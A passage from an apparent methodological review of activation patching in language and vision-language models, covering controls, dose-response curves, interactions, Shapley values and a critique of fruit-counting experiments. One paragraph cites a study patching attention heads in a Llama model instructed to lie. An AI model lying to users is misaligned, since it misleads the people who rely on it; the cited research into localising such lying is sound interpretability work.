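Niu and colleagues combined the two ideas to trace a route between positions. They swapped the entries in a chart's legend so that the question referred to a different bar. Restoring the legend tokens at an early layer had an effect of 0.91 in InternVL3.5 and 0.97 in Qwen2.5-VL. They then repeated this patch, but at a deeper layer they reset the series name in the prompt to its values from the corrupted run. The effect fell to 0.70 and 0.54. When they instead reset the name of the axis category, the effect stayed at 0.91 and 0.93. So part of the legend's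 effect passed through the series name.

### Hybrid states

When a run mixes clean and corrupted positions, its later layers receive a hybrid state. The model could produce some of these states without patching. If the words hold only shares of the count, restoring the second word of the corrupted list gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the same shares the model would produce for a list with an apple in second place. If the words hold running totals, the same patch gives 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, which no list of fruit would produce, because a running total cannot jump from 0 to 2 in one word or fall back to 0.

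In that case, the output shows how the model handles a contradiction, which may differ from how it handles any real list. The problem is likely to grow with depth. Before the first layer, any mix of two matched lists is also a possible list. In later layers, each vector may hold information about its neighbours that no longer fits them. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, identifies unusual activations as a limitation of patching, especially patching with zeros.

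Niu and colleagues measured how much worse patching works when the donors don't match, using groups of four charts. Each group had an original chart, one with a taller bar, one with a new axis scale, and one with both changes. The original bar reads v. Raising it by one tick adds s to the reading, and changing the scale doubles it, so the right answers are v, v + s, 2v and 2(v + s). In one condition, the bar tokens came from the chart with only the taller bar and the axis tokens from the chart with only the new scale. In the other, both sets came from the chart with both changes.

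InternVL3.5 had an effect of 0.977 with either separate donors or a single donor. Qwen2.5-VL had an effect of 0.803 with separate donors and 0.867 with a single donor, and it ranked the right answer first in 91% and 99.6% of cases respectively. The mismatch between donors therefore did little harm, but these patches went in before the first layer of the language model. When the researchers patched deeper layers, Qwen2.5-VL's results declined earlier with separate donors than with a single donor, so a hybrid of running totals halfway through a model may not be as harmless.

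### Controls

A patch can change the output for reasons other than the information it carries. The simplest control, used by You et al., is to replace an activation with itself. If the output changes, the code has a fault. They also add random perturbations of the same size as each patch and subtract their effect from the patch's effect. After this subtraction, patches in both directions had statistically significant effects on the model's decision, as predicted, in 18 of 36 comparisons.

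*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* uses a graded version of the random control, replacing each successful patch with a vector of the same length that points partly or wholly in a random direction. If the answer stays the same when the direction is fully random, the patch's effect probably came from the size of the disturbance.

Two patches over many positions can be equal in total size or equal in size at each position. Zhang and colleagues rescaled alternative versions of a reference patch by different rules. On 304 new inputs to a Llama model, matching the total size across positions lost 11 of the 175 answer changes that the reference patch produced and added one new change. Matching the overall shift in the model's output probabilities preserved all 175. But on a small set of 24 sentences about gender, matching the size at each position came closest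 to the reference. Because no single rule was best throughout, researchers who use a random control for a set of positions should state which quantity they hold equal.

Patching from an unrelated donor prompt tests whether the patch carries the quantity under study or something specific to the matched input. Wessel gave Gemma 2-2B patterns of three tokens, such as one in which the third repeats the first, and asked it to complete a new one. With one example, it was right 16.5% of the time. Wessel then took the activations of a group of heads thought to carry the rule from a donor prompt with ten examples and patched them in. Accuracy rose to 70.5% when the donor shared tokens with the target, and to 54.0% when it had the same rule but entirely different tokens. About two-thirds of the gain therefore did not depend on the particular tokens. For the apple lists, the equivalent would be to patch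 in activations from a list of seven oranges. If the patched positions hold the number separately from the fruit, the answer should still move to 7.

It also helps to patch an equal number of other components or positions as a control. In the same experiment, Wessel patched randomly chosen heads and accuracy fell to 9.0%, below the unpatched 16.5%. A random patch can thus lower accuracy by itself, so the unpatched run is not always the right baseline. For positions, Niu and colleagues reset the bars at a different label on the axis after restoring the legend, and the effect did not change. They also repeated the comparison between the top and body of a bar using only cases in which the top had no more tokens than the body, and the gap in InternVL3.5 stayed at 0.44. In a counting task, words from elsewhere in the prompt are a safer control than random words from the same list, which may also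 hold part of the count.

The last control is to patch every position in the sequence. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* avoids this as uninformative, because overwriting the residual stream at every position just reproduces the donor's run. But because the result is known in advance, it is a good check on the set-up. The effect should be exactly 1 in both directions, and a lower value can reveal a missing position, a partial patch or a bypass such as reused keys and values. The check can't detect the problem with windows of layers, because patching every position still gives 1 in that case.

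Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, report a case that fails this check. They asked audio-language models whether a speaker was making a statement or asking a question, and patched between recordings of the two. In Phi-4, patching only the answer position at a later layer moved the log-odds by 1.69 towards "question" in one patching direction and by 1.80 towards "statement" in the other. The same patch at layer 1 had no effect, as it should before any information has reached the answer position. But patching all positions at the later layer moved the log-odds towards "question" in both patching directions, by 3.19 and 1.65.

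Peng and Nuchged consider this unsurprising when so many states change, and take it as further evidence that the answer position is what matters. The identity suggests another explanation, that the replacement was probably incomplete or misaligned. A complete replacement would have reproduced the donor's answer each time, so the two shifts would have been equal and opposite. One possible cause is that two recordings of the same sentence rarely have the same length, so their tokens don't line up.

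## Reading the curve as more positions are patched

A dose-response curve plots the normalised effect of a patch against k, the number of positions patched together. It starts at 0, and it ends at 1 if the patches eventually cover every position that matters. The shape in between depends on how later layers combine the positions, so the curve can help distinguish a quantity summed across positions from one copied at several positions.

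Take N positions at one layer, and patch random sets of each size. Let D(k) be the average effect of denoising k positions, and Z(k) the average effect of noising k positions. Noising k positions leaves the other N − k clean, and those are also a random set, so the complement identity gives

Z(k) = 1 − D(N − k)

Where the identity holds, turning the denoising curve upside down and reading it from right to left therefore gives the noising curve.

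### Five ways to combine N positions

If the reader sums shares, the denoising curve is a straight line. Each position has a k/N chance of belonging to a random set of size k, so the set restores k/N of the total on average, even if the shares are unequal. The noising curve is 1 − (N − k)/N, which is also k/N.

A reader that averages with fixed, even weights gives the same line, because the normalised effect cancels the division by N.

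If every position holds a copy and any one clean copy is enough, denoising has its full effect at k = 1, and noising has no effect until it reaches the last copy. A reader that takes the maximum behaves this way when the clean total is the larger one.

Some readers may need at least m of the N clean copies. Denoising then works from k = m, and noising works from k = N − m + 1, when fewer than m clean copies remain. If the reader needs all N, denoising works only at k = N, and noising works from k = 1.

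With ten positions, the curves are:

| Reader | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | k/10 | k/10 |
| Average, even weights | k/10 | k/10 |
| Any one of ten | 1 from k = 1 | 1 only at k = 10 |
| At least four of ten | 1 from k = 4 | 1 from k = 7 |
| All ten | 1 only at k = 10 | 1 from k = 1 |

Redundancy means the model holds more copies than it needs. With more spare copies, denoising saturates after fewer positions are patched, and noising takes effect only after more are patched. The two thresholds always add up to N + 1, so at a single layer either one can be calculated from the other.

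With softmax attention, restoring any one copy can recover most of the effect, but not all of it. In the apple example, where a copy of 7 receives about 55 times the weight of a copy of 3, restoring one of seven copies has an effect of 0.90, and restoring two has an effect of 0.96. Noising five of the seven has an effect of only 0.04, which rises to 0.10 when six are noised.

A maximum over running totals gives a more gradual curve, because the positions hold different numbers. The clean totals are 1 to 7 and the corrupted ones are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. Restoring the fifth word alone raises the maximum from 3 to 5, while restoring only the second changes nothing. Averaged over random sets, the effect is 0.36 for one restored word, 0.60 for two and 0.75 for three.

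### Ten positions with three copies

Usually only some of the patched positions hold the total, and the researcher doesn't know which. Suppose that three of ten positions hold a copy and any one of them is enough. A random set of k positions fails to restore the answer only if it misses all three copies. There are C(10,k) sets of size k, and C(7,k) of them come entirely from the seven other positions, so

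D(k) = 1 − C(7,k)/C(10,k)

When k = 2, for example, 21 of the 45 possible sets miss every copy, so the effect is 1 − 21/45 = 0.53. The complement identity gives the noising curve. Noising eight positions leaves two clean, so its effect is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47.

| Positions patched | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.47 |
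| 9 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

The averages rise smoothly, but no single set has a partial effect. Of the 252 sets of five positions, 231 restore the answer completely and 21 do nothing. If a researcher adds positions one at a time in a random order, the curve for that order rises in a single step, after 2.75 positions on average. Readers who see only the average could think that each position contributes a little, so a paper should also show the spread across sets.

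All-or-nothing results also make the average noisy. With ten random sets of two positions, the standard error is about 0.16, so the estimate could easily come out at 0.3 or 0.8. Running all 45 sets would be better here.

Once the researcher suspects that several positions hold copies of the total, patching single positions is more informative than patching large sets. Denoising each position alone would identify exactly the three that hold the total. Noising those three together should then remove the whole answer, while noising three random positions would do so only 1 time in 120.

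The curve also flattens when the most effective positions are patched first, even if the reader just sums their contributions. Four positions that contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give running totals of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 in that order, while random order gives 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1 on average. *Mutual Enhancement Between Global Tokens and Patch Tokens* (2026) adds up the information in image tokens starting with those that add most to a global summary. Such a curve shows how few tokens could suffice, but its flattening is not evidence of redundancy.

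Some similar-looking curves count the successes of single patches instead of measuring the effect of a joint patch. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* builds a growing list of single patches and counts the examples that at least one of them fixes. This count can't fall as the list grows, whereas the effect of a joint patch can fall as positions are added. When the model was allowed a longer answer, the best single location in the first quarter of the reasoning fixed 71% or 80% of examples, depending on the length allowed.

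### Saturation that comes from the metric

The choice of output measure can also turn a straight line into a curve. Suppose the logit gap between the clean answer, 7, and the corrupted answer, 3, starts at −4, and patching each of ten positions adds 0.8. The gap rises in equal steps to +4. If all the probability is on these two answers, the probability of 7 is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)).

| Positions restored | Logit gap | Normalised logit difference | Probability of 7 | Top answer | Expected count |
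|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 0 | 0.02 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | −1.6 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | tie | 5.0 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 7 | 6.3 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 7 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1 | 0.98 | 7 | 6.9 |

The last three positions add as much to the logit gap as any other three, but they raise the probability by only 0.15. A researcher who plotted probability might conclude that seven positions hold nearly all of the quantity and the rest are redundant. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most because it is roughly linear in what each component adds to the residual stream.

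The flip rate is the fraction of runs in which the patch makes the clean answer the top one. In this example it is 0 when up to four positions are patched and 1 when six or more are, the same pattern that would appear if the component reading the quantity needed a fixed number of copies. When input pairs start from different logit gaps, they flip at different points, so the average becomes smooth again, with a slope that depends partly on the choice of pairs.

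Flip rates are especially misleading for counts because the model can give answers between the corrupted count and the clean one. Suppose that each of the four changed words in the apple lists adds 1 to the answer, and the model is always confident. Restoring them one by one gives 4, 5, 6 and 7. The expected count rises by a quarter of the gap each time, but the rate of answering 7 stays at 0 until the fourth word is restored. In the noising direction, corrupting a single word stops the model from answering 7. Both flip-rate curves would suggest that the reader needs every word, although it only adds them up.

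*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports both kinds of measure for a task where a model picks the largest number. In some cases with three numbers, patching moved the normalised logit difference but almost never produced the predicted answer. The paper treats that logit result as a measure of how far the output moved, not as a change of answer.

With logit difference and expected count, damage can look like recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that indiscriminate damage to the model pulls its output towards uniform, which lowers the score of the wrong answer. In the example above, a patch that made 3 and 7 equally likely would close half of the logit gap, an effect of 0.5. If it spread the probability evenly over the numbers 1 to 10, the expected count would be 5.5, an effect of about 0.63. Faulty patches do more damage when they cover more positions, so a curve that levels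 off near these values needs checking. Looking at the probability of each answer separately would reveal the problem.

Zhang and Nanda observe that probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If a patch lowers the logit gap from −4 to −5, the normalised logit difference falls by 0.125, but the probability falls only from 0.018 to 0.007. For counts, it is probably best to plot the logit difference and the expected count together and use the flip rate as a final check.

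### Interaction between positions

The interaction between two positions is their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects. For denoising,

interaction = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

If A and B are the only positions that matter, this interaction equals the effect of noising either one minus the effect of denoising it, so it is again +1 for an AND reader, −1 for an OR reader and 0 for an ADDER. The sign flips if the interaction is computed from noising effects, so a paper that reports "negative interaction" should state the direction of patching.

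When other positions matter, the interaction also depends on their state. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies models that control robots, therefore averages it over many contexts:

interaction in context S = D(S, A and B) − D(S and A) − D(S and B) + D(S)

where S is the set of other inputs already present. The paper takes a positive average as a sign that two inputs complement each other, and a negative one as a sign of redundancy or suppression. With three copies among ten positions, two of the copies have an interaction of −1 while the third is corrupted and 0 once it is clean. If contexts of every size count equally, the average is −0.5.

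Interactions can also cancel out completely in an average. Suppose the reader needs two of three copies. If the third copy is corrupted, the other two must both be clean, and their interaction is +1. If the third copy is clean, either of the other two is enough, and their interaction is −1. The average over the two contexts is 0, as it would be if the effects of the copies simply added.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) make this case more generally in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. They prove that a single signed score per pair cannot separate redundancy from synergy for a function that outputs whether the number of 1s among three inputs is odd. Some standard scores are 0 for each pair, and others divide the three-way effect among the pairs, giving values of a quarter. Aghilar and colleagues suggest separately recording the largest positive and largest negative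 interactions across contexts. For the reader that needs two of three copies, both would have magnitude 1.

One study measured all 1,024 subsets of ten attention heads in GPT-2 on the indirect object task. Pairs of name mover heads had an average synergy of 0.272 and an average redundancy of 0.165, so their effects reinforced each other in some contexts and overlapped in others. Name mover head 10.0 had an effect of −0.235 when tested alone, but improved the result by 0.783 in its most favourable context. Testing every subset of ten token positions would take the same number of runs, which is feasible for a small model.

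Strong interactions can even make a curve fall as the set grows. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. Noising the other 118 heads alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so the interaction between the two groups was about −2.5. The other heads raised the logit difference when the circuit was intact, but shifted the output towards the wrong name when the circuit was noised.

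In the chart experiments of Niu and colleagues, patching a coarse selection of tokens in Qwen2.5-VL had an effect of 0.912 for the changed top of a bar, 0.420 for its unchanged body and 0.950 for both together. The interaction is about −0.38, which suggests that the body mostly repeated what the top already supplied. Some of this overlap may arise because the two selections can share tokens at the border. Probability saturation is unlikely to explain the negative interaction, because the effect was measured as a difference in log-probabilities.

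*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) found the reverse. The researchers trained vectors that changed a model's answer when placed before a logic problem. They then restored activations from a run without these vectors. At the latest layer they compared, restoring every token of the prompt undid 74–82% of the change in three models. Restoring only the tokens of the logical statements undid almost none of it. Restoring only the answer position undid 43% in Qwen3-8B and almost none in the other two models.

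This could happen if a component needs information from several regions at once. But the missing information may instead be in tokens that are part of the full prompt but outside both smaller regions. Restoring the statements and the answer position together would help distinguish these explanations.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a joint effect among the positions that produced it. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. In patching, a researcher imagines adding the positions in every possible order, and gives each position the average change that it makes when its turn comes. In the form that *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) uses, a set S that does not contain position i has the weight

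|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!

where |S| is the number of positions in S. The Shapley value of i is the weighted sum, over all such sets, of the extra effect of adding i to S.

Two positions can be patched in only two orders. Suppose denoising A alone has an effect of 0.7, denoising B alone has an effect of 0.5, and denoising both has an effect of 1. The interaction is then 1 − 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.2.

- If A comes first, it adds 0.7, and B then adds 0.3.
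- If B comes first, it adds 0.5, and A then adds 0.5.

A's Shapley value is (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6, and B's is (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4. Each equals the position's single effect plus half the interaction, and the two values sum to 1. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves more generally that Shapley values split every interaction evenly among its members. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses this to save time by keeping only the single effects and half of each pair's interaction. That approximation suits cases where higher-order interactions are weak, so it would be risky for a total with many copies.

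Noising gives the same Shapley values as denoising. In the example, the noising effects are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, by the complement identity. Their interaction is +0.2, and adding half of it to each effect again gives 0.6 and 0.4. The values match for any number of positions, because noising the positions in one order passes through the same mixed states as denoising them in the reverse order.

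A Shapley value gives one number for both directions, so it discards the difference between them that reveals redundancy. If N positions play identical roles, each has a Shapley value of 1/N, whether the model sums them, needs any one of them or needs them all. With three copies among ten positions, each copy gets 1/3 and the other positions get 0. Shapley values can therefore help to find the positions that matter, but the researcher still needs the curves to see how the model combines them.

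### Different mechanisms with the same curve

Several explanations usually fit both the noising and denoising curves. Suppose that three of ten positions hold a copy and the reader needs two of them. Denoising three, five, seven or nine random positions then has an average effect of 0.18, 0.50, 0.82 or 1. The evenly rising logit gap gave probabilities of 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 and 0.96 at the same points. Ordinary sampling error would hide the difference between a vote among three copies and a plain sum plotted as a probability. Each mechanism also gives approximately the same curve for noising as for denoising, so agreement between the two directions does not prove that the reader adds.

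Measuring each set separately would distinguish the vote from the sum, because each set of five positions has an effect of 0 or 1 under the vote, while every such set gives a probability of 0.50 under the sum. Plotting the logit difference would also distinguish them, because the sum then becomes a straight line and the vote stays curved.

| Average curves | Possible explanations | What separates them |
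|---|---|---|
| Straight in both directions | Shares, copies with even weights, or one position that holds everything | Patch single positions, then patch only the unchanged words |
| Denoising early, noising late | A few copies, or a maximum over running totals | Compare individual sets of the same size |
| Denoising late, noising early | A reader that needs every position, one that needs a few critical positions, or a sum scored by flip rate | Patch all positions except one, and use the expected count |
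| The same S-shape in both directions | A vote among copies, or a sum plotted as a probability | Compare individual sets, and use the logit difference |

The straight line is the most ambiguous shape. If one position holds the whole total, a random set of k of the N positions includes it with probability k/N, so the average effect is the same as with ten equal shares. Patching positions one at a time distinguishes the two cases. Shares and evenly weighted copies can also look alike, but they differ at unchanged words. In the apple lists, restoring the last three words has no effect if the positions hold shares, and an effect of 3/7 (0.43) if they hold evenly weighted copies.

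If the list has a fixed length, patching cannot distinguish a sum from an average, whichever positions the researcher chooses. Telling them apart requires adding the same number of pears to both lists and comparing the unnormalised change in the reader's output at the two lengths. If seven extra pears double the length, restoring one apple still adds 1 to a sum, but its effect on an average falls from 1/7 to 1/14.

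### Published curves

Few papers plot the effect against the number of token positions patched. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) gives one of the clearest examples, although it studies the identity of a task, not a count. Cheng and Zhang gave Llama-3.2-3B five worked examples of one task, such as repeating a word. At layer 8 of 28, they replaced the activations at the examples' output tokens with average activations from prompts for another task, such as capitalizing a word. They counted how often the model switched to the new task. For each number of positions, they tried ten random sets and averaged the results over three pairs of tasks.

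| Output positions replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the new task | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

Cheng and Zhang conclude that the information is distributed with little redundancy and that every output position contributes something necessary. The curve rules out a single copy that is enough by itself, but it doesn't show that all 19 positions are necessary. Suppose only three positions matter and all three are required. A random set of ten out of 19 contains all three with probability (10 × 9 × 8)/(19 × 18 × 17), or 0.12. Repeating this calculation for each number of patched positions and scaling by the full patch's 90% success rate gives 0%, 0%, 1%, 3%, 11% and 90%, which is very close to the measured curve.

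Other results in the paper constrain this explanation but don't rule it out. Replacing every other position gave only 2%, and replacing the first and last token of each example gave 0%, so the critical positions would have to fall outside those patterns. For one pair of tasks, shuffling the replacement vectors among positions still gave 55%, compared with 95% without shuffling. This suggests that the positions are partly interchangeable, which favours a reader that depends on many positions over one that depends on three particular ones.

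When Cheng and Zhang added strong random noise at the last token of the examples, accuracy did not fall at any layer. It should have fallen if the model needed every position. Both results would fit a model that needs most positions but can do without one. However, they noised only one such position, and random noise may disrupt the model less than a consistent signal for a different task.

A direct test would be to replace 18 of the 19 positions, leaving out a different one each time. If every position is necessary, all 19 sets should fail. If only three are necessary, 16 sets should work. If some large number below 19 is enough, regardless of which ones, all 19 sets should work. Plotting the logit difference for the same sets would also help, because the published measure is a flip rate, which could make a steady rise look like a threshold.

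The three pairs of tasks were also chosen for their high transfer. Across all 56 pairs, replacing every output position worked only 16.7% of the time on average. The noising curve can't be derived from this one, because the final question's tokens stayed unpatched, and noise there disrupted 53% to 100% of answers in layers 0 to 14.

Older work used nested sets instead of random ones. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) patched 46 attention heads in a model instructed to lie about true-or-false questions, at the last 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 positions. Patching ten positions instead of five made no difference, but patching 20 or more raised accuracy. The paper suggests that the heads do nothing relevant at the five added positions. That is plausible, but those positions might matter only in combination with earlier ones. Patching the last 30 positions except those five would test this.

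The published curves for counts are very short. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, the clean image had four objects and the corrupted image had only one of them, a rectangle. Restoring the rectangle's token at layers 6 to 8 raised the answer from 1 to 2. Restoring one of the missing squares as well raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but adding a second square never raised it to 4. The researchers chose these sets by hand, and no set included all three missing squares, so the curve stops before the point where a sum over positions would have to reach 4.

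## What patching shows about counts in lists of words

Hasani and colleagues ran many patching experiments in which they gave Qwen2.5 7B a list of one to nine fruits and asked how many items it contained. Some lists repeated one word and others mixed several, and the question came either before or after the list. The paper also covers images, and a supplement repeats many of the text experiments on Llama3.

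Each experiment copies activations from a source list into a target list. These lists usually have different numbers of items, unlike the matched apple lists, so the researchers pair items by counting from the start or end of each list.

### The causal influence score

For each patch, the researchers write down the answer that their hypothesis predicts and compare it with the answer the target list gave before the patch:

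causal influence = ½ × (rise in probability of the predicted answer + fall in probability of the original answer)

If a patch moves all the probability from the original answer to the predicted one, the score is 1. If the predicted answer rises from 0 to 0.6 and the original falls from 1 to 0.2, the score is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7.

A patch that only breaks the model can score up to 0.5, because the original answer can lose its probability without the predicted answer gaining any. A score s above 0.5 guarantees that the predicted answer's probability rose by at least 2s − 1. The highest possible score also depends on the probabilities before the patch. If the original answer starts at only 0.4, even a perfect patch scores just 0.7.

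### CountScope

Hasani and colleagues built a tool called CountScope to find out what number a single token carries. It is a short prompt with one placeholder item and a question about how many items there are. They copy a token's activations from another list into the placeholder and read the number from the model's answer.

The table gives the probability of the expected number when the question came first. The expected number for an item is its place in the list, and for a comma it is the place of the next item.

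| Place in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item, one word repeated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Item, all words different | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Comma before it, one word repeated | – | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Comma before it, all words different | – | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

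This looks like a series of running totals. Apart from the first comma, which gives 1, each comma gives a count one higher than the item before it. In mixed lists, the counts at the items become inaccurate after the third or fourth word, while those at the commas stay accurate to the end.

In a plain list, though, an item's running total equals its position. Grouped lists separate the two. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four peaches, CountScope favours 4 over 9 for the last peach. If apples return after a long interruption, their count restarts from 1, but it continues after a single different item. So a token often holds the length of the current group, which may not be the answer to the question.

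Hasani and colleagues also transferred only the layers up to a chosen depth. The number 1 became readable at about layer 5 of 28 and the number 9 at about layer 16. That would be consistent with a running total that needs at least one layer each time it is passed along, although larger numbers may simply be harder to tell apart.

CountScope is a form of denoising, and it shows only that a token's activations are enough to produce a number in a different prompt. Testing whether the model uses those activations to answer the original question requires patching in the original prompt.

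### The list, the question and the last item

The first such patches covered whole segments of the prompt, with the question after the list. Replacing the list's activations with those from a source list with a different count scored 0.61 for the source's count, which means that count's probability rose by at least 0.22 on average. Replacing the question's activations scored 0.02. The question's tokens can attend to the list, so they could have held copies of the total, but apparently they did not hold enough information to change the answer.

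Setting activations to zero gave a similar contrast. Zeroing the whole list lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.73, while zeroing the question lowered it by 0.03. However, zeroing only the last item lowered it by 0.95, more than zeroing the whole list did.

The supplement from Hasani and colleagues helps to explain this, because it gives the loss for each list length.

| Items in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
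|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when the whole list is zeroed | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These figures average 0.65. The matching figures for images average 0.73, so the main text seems to have swapped the two. Lists of one and two items lower the text average, which is 0.82 without them.

That still leaves a gap to 0.95. A model with no list to read has to use some default answer, which will sometimes be right. But if the model has lost only the last of seven apples, it can still read a 6 from the sixth. It would then confidently give a wrong answer, and the probability of 7 would drop almost to zero.

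### Continued counting

If the model passes a running total along the list, a researcher should be able to insert a false total and watch the model count on from it. Hasani and colleagues copied the last k items of the source list over the first k items of the target list and let the model process the rest. Their hypothesis predicts

answer = source count + target count − k

If the source list has five apples, the target list has four, and k = 2, the last two source items hold running counts of 4 and 5. After they replace the first two target items, the third target item should hold 6 and the fourth 7, and the formula also gives 5 + 4 − 2 = 7. If each position held only a 1 for its own item, the patch would replace two 1s with two other 1s, and the answer would stay at 4.

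The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 with the question first. The scores come from the main paper and the probabilities from the supplement.

| Items patched (k) | Prediction for the example | Score | Probability of predicted answer | Probability of original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The scores at k = 1 and k = 3 are misleading. At k = 1, the 0.23 comes entirely from the original answer weakening, and the predicted answer never appears. At k = 3, the score falls although the patch works better. When the source has three items, the formula predicts 3 + target − 3, which is the target's original count, so any rise in the predicted answer cancels out and the score is 0. If 28% of the pairs were of this kind, a patch that succeeded every time would score 0.72.

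The probability of the predicted answer is 0.00 with one patched item, 0.82 with two and 1.00 with three. For Llama3, the probabilities are 0.03, 0.70 and 0.86. In both models, patching one item is not enough to produce the predicted answer, but patching two usually is. These three points can't establish a threshold, partly because the predicted answer changes with k and partly because the patches differ in kind. One item is a single word, two items include the comma between them, and three include two commas, so the patches cover 1, 3 and 5 words and commas in total.

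The supplement also patches words and commas separately. At k = 2 in Qwen2.5, patching only the two words gave the predicted answer a probability of 0.58, and patching only the comma gave it 0.23. In Llama3, the comma mattered more than the words (0.41 against 0.17). So part of the jump from one item to two comes from adding a comma.

Hasani and colleagues conclude that the counter is memoryless: it updates the latest total, whereas some small transformers trained to count recompute the sum from all earlier items. The results for two and three items support the claim that it updates a total, since the count continues from the false one. The result for one item fits less well, because the count does not continue from the patched apple even though that is the most recent item before the second apple. This may be because the patch leaves the comma between them unchanged. To test whether only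 the latest total matters, one could patch the second apple and the comma after it and leave everything earlier unchanged. A memoryless counter should still continue from the patched total.

With the question after the list, the scores fell to 0.10, 0.16 and 0.16. Part of the drop arises because the model gave the original answer a lower probability even without a patch. A patch of commas at k = 1 contains no comma and changes nothing, so the supplement's row for it serves as an unpatched baseline. In that row, the original answer had a probability of 1.00 with the question first and only 0.40 with the question last. But the predicted answer also had a low probability, 0.10 for two items and 0.23 for three. The model processes the list before the question that requires counting, so it may not keep a total that later items can build on.

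### Reading the largest count

The last item of a list holds the full count, so swapping it between two lists ought to swap the answers. Hasani and colleagues found that this happened only when the source list was longer. When it was shorter, the answer tended to fall by one. They propose that the model reads the largest count anywhere in the list:

answer = max(source count, target count − k)

where k is now the number of items swapped at the end. With seven and three apples, the two directions look like this:

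| Patch | Counts held by the target's items | Largest count | If the model read only the last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last item of seven into three | 1, 2, 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Last item of three into seven | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Last two items of three into seven | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3 | 5 | 3 |

The first patch has a normalised effect of 1 and the second only 0.25. This is why zeroing the last item looks decisive and swapping it often does not. The zeroing test counted a fall from 7 to 6 as an almost complete loss, while the swapping test measured what the answer changed to.

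With the question first, the rule scored 0.54 for one item from a longer source and 0.25 for one from a shorter source. For two items, the scores were 0.80 and 0.49. In the supplement, the scores for Qwen2.5 with both directions pooled are 0.60 for one item and 0.95 for two. Both are higher than the main table's scores for either direction. An average can't exceed all the values it combines, so the two tables must use different samples or settings.

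The comma before the last item is probably one reason why a single swap works poorly. According to CountScope, in a list of seven apples that comma already holds a 7. The supplement shows what happens when the patch includes or omits it:

| Patched at the end of the target list | Probability of original answer | Probability of predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Last item | 0.38 | 0.59 |
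| Last two items | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| The comma between them | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Last two items and the comma | 0.00 | 0.91 |

Replacing both the words and the comma removes the original answer entirely, while replacing only one of them leaves it at about 0.43. The separate losses of 0.57 and 0.56 roughly add up to the full loss, which is consistent with either an ADDER or a maximum. A maximum acts like an OR reader when the source is longer and like an AND reader when it is shorter, so averaging over equal numbers of each gives an effect of 0.5 for each part and 1 for both together. Reporting the last four rows separately for longer and shorter sources would distinguish the two explanations.

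When the question came last, the rule did badly, scoring 0.05 and 0.11 for one item and 0.10 and 0.32 for two. Swapping the entire list in this order had scored 0.61. I read this contrast as a sign that the total is spread more widely when the question comes last, which is when patching one or two positions is least informative.

However, the two tests can't have used identical prompts. For zeroing to lower an answer's probability by 0.95, that probability must start at 0.95 or higher, but in the question-last swaps it was about 0.43 in Qwen2.5 before patching. Some of the 0.95 drop may also come from general damage caused by zeroing.

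### Overwriting the commas

To set the commas against the words, Hasani and colleagues copied the first comma's activations over every later comma. The words stayed as they were, but all the commas now carried a 1. The main paper reports that the probability of the right answer fell by 0.75 for repeated words and 0.97 for mixed ones. The supplement's figures average 0.80 and 0.85:

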